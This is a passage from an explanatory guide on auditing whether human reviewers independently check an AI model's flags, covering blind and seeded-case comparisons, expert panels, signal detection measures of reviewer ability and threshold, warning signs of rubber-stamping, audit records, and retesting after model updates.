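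Berger and colleagues found that people often make the same mistakes as an AI without seeing its answers. When one person disagreed with a wrong AI, a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer avoided its mistake only 47% of the time.

The best way to measure deference is to compare cases where reviewers see the model's score with cases where they don't. If reviewers share 24 errors with the model in 400 cases with the score shown, but 13 in 400 cases with it hidden, the difference of 11 is a reasonable estimate of how many shared errors deference adds. The sample should also include claims the model didn't flag. Among flagged claims, every model error is an honest claim wrongly flagged, so a reviewer who suspects everyone will make the same errors without seeing a score.

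The panel must not see the model's finding or the reviewer's verdict. It should also gather new evidence where it can, because a panel that relies on the same misleading records may mark a shared error as a correct decision. The sample must include cases where the reviewer and the model agreed, since shared errors occur only there. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. The panel is expensive, because if three people each spend half an hour per case, a sample of 400 cases takes 600 hours of staff time.

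### Separating ability from threshold

An override rate mixes two things. One is how well the reviewer can tell false flags from correct ones, and the other is how much evidence she wants before she overrides. *Signal detection theory*, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates them:

*d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

*H* is the share of false flags the reviewer overrides, and *F* is the share of correct flags she overrides. Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. A higher *d′* means she is better at telling false flags from correct ones, and a higher *c* means she needs more evidence to override a flag.

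The blind reviewer in the earlier examples overrides 80% of false flags and 10% of correct ones. Her *d′* is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and her *c* is −½ × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. The table compares her with three other reviewers, assuming that one flag in ten is false.

| Reviewer | *H* | *F* | Override rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind reviewer | 80% | 10% | 17% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Equally able, but wants more evidence | 50% | 1.7% | 6.5% | 2.12 | 1.06 |
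| Accepts 70% of flags unexamined | 24% | 3% | 5.1% | 1.17 | 1.29 |
| Overrides at random | 17% | 17% | 17% | 0 | 0.95 |

The blind reviewer and the random one have the same override rate, although only one of them is useful. The two reviewers with low override rates need different remedies. One already reads the files and could catch more false flags with a lower threshold, while the other needs to start reading the files.

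Seeded cases provide *H* and *F* if they include both wrong and correct findings. When a rate is 0 or 1, Z is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a standard correction, replacing 0 with 0.5 ÷ *n* and 1 with (*n* − 0.5) ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of cases behind the rate. If each reviewer has only a few cases, both measures are too noisy to compare individuals.

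These measures can detect an influence that doesn't show up in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people decided whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. People given recommendations from GPT-4, which were right 70% of the time, needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than people working alone (*c* was 0.19 lower, or 0.34 lower when explanations came with the recommendations). Neither accuracy nor *d′* differed significantly. People who explored the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people working alone. The task was a word puzzle with 20 rounds per person, so the size of these effects may be different when people review case files.

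*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person who wants the best result from a useful alarm should apply one threshold when it sounds and another when it doesn't. Shifting the threshold this way is sensible for someone who makes the final decision with the model's help, but not for a reviewer whose verdict is supposed to be a separate opinion.

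### What routine figures can show

Most agencies already collect review times, override rates and appeal results. These figures are cheap, and they can justify a closer look.

A very short review time can prove that nobody read the file, but a long one is much weaker proof of an independent review, since the reviewer may have spent it looking for evidence that supports the score. The workers who labelled conversations about health took longer with GPT-4's suggestions than without them, and still shifted their labels towards them.

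A sudden change in the override rate is worth investigating, but without a blind comparison, the rate itself is weak evidence of whether review is independent. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. If officers who couldn't see the recommendation would have agreed with it 93% of the time, the framing effect is 2 percentage points, but if they would have agreed 70% of the time, it is 25. Frequent overrides are just as hard to interpret. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of risk tools in criminal courts, notes that judges often override the tools but that there is limited evidence on when this improves decisions.

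Reversals on appeal identify real mistakes that the review missed, but only in cases that somebody appealed. A reversal may also rest on a document that the reviewer never had. Reversed cases may be most useful as seeded cases, because the agency now knows the right answer.

### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement is much higher in shown cases than in blind ones | The finding influences the verdict | Reveal it only after the first judgement |
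| Agreement is close to 100% even in blind cases | The finding leaks, or the model is very good | Walk through the process as a reviewer, then plant wrong findings |
| Reviewers catch most seeded errors, but the panel finds many real ones | The seeded cases are too easy or recognisable | Build new ones from the model's real mistakes |
| First judgements often change after the reveal, nearly always towards the model | Placeholder verdicts | Make the locked entry count |
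| Verdicts arrive faster than anyone could read the file | Too many cases per hour | Send fewer cases to review |
| Overrides drop before appraisals or at the end of the month | Quotas or agreement targets | Remove the target and check a sample of all verdicts |
| The same written reason appears in unrelated cases | Routine confirmation | Ask for a document and its date |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. For example, reviewers will give nearly identical reasons for nearly identical claims. The auditor should therefore read some of the files before recommending a fix.

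### Records an auditor needs

Ordinary records can reveal influence if they are detailed enough. De Vries and colleagues measured agreement between Scottish mammogram readers with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

They then compared each reader's agreement with the same partners when reading first and when reading second. The order made a significant difference for four of the ten readers they could test, which shouldn't happen if both people judge independently. The records didn't show whether a second reader had chosen to look at the first reader's opinion, so the researchers couldn't link the influence to that choice.

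For every case, an agency should therefore keep:

- the model's version, threshold, score and rationale, including for cases where it hid them
- the documents in the file, and which ones the reviewer opened
- the time when the reviewer opened the file, locked each entry and saw the finding
- each verdict, with its confidence and reason
- the adjudicator's verdict and reason
- whether the case was shown, blind or seeded, and how the software chose it
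- the final decision, any appeal, and any evidence that arrived later

A reviewer's reasons matter when they agree with the model as well as when they override it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) recommends logging whether and why the person agreed with a prediction, and suggests that requiring reasons is probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping. It adds that researchers still need to find out which kinds of documentation improve decisions.

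These logs also record each reviewer's working day in detail. If managers can use them to rank staff, reviewers will start changing how they work to look better in the logs, perhaps by leaving files open to lengthen their review times. The agency should replace reviewers' names with codes in the records it gives auditors, and keep the list that matches codes to names elsewhere. An outside auditor also needs the raw records and the right to choose the sample, since a team that selects its own best files can pass almost any audit.

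### Repeating the tests and handling model updates

The agency can hide the finding in a tenth of cases continuously and get results every month. Planting about 60 wrong findings a quarter, mixed with some correct ones, would give a rough catch rate without taking up much of the queue. The opposite-findings test and the expert panel cost more, so running each once a year may be enough. These intervals are a matter of judgement. The agency should also repeat the tests after it redesigns the screen, raises the workload or replaces many of its reviewers.

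Override rates from before a model update are a poor baseline for those after it. Suppose an update reduces the share of flags that are false from 10% to 3%. A reviewer who still overrides 80% of false flags and 10% of correct ones will see her override rate fall from 17% to about 12%, though her ability and threshold haven't changed. An auditor who looked only at the override rate might conclude that she had started deferring to the model.

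Her behaviour may change too. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, warns that a rise in a tool's false alarms could alter how much people rely on it. An improvement could make reviewers less watchful just as the remaining errors become rarer and less familiar. The agency should therefore treat each version of the model separately:

1. Before launch, it runs the new version silently on cases that the panel has already judged, and counts both kinds of error.
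2. It writes new seeded cases based on the new version's mistakes.
3. It tells reviewers the new error rate and what kinds of facts the model still can't take into account.
4. It starts new counts of agreement and catches, and hides the finding in more cases for the first few weeks so that it gets an early result.
5. It recalculates whether the review still removes more harm than it causes.

If the new version produces many more false flags than expected, the agency should stop acting on its flags until it has fixed the model or found enough reviewers to handle them.
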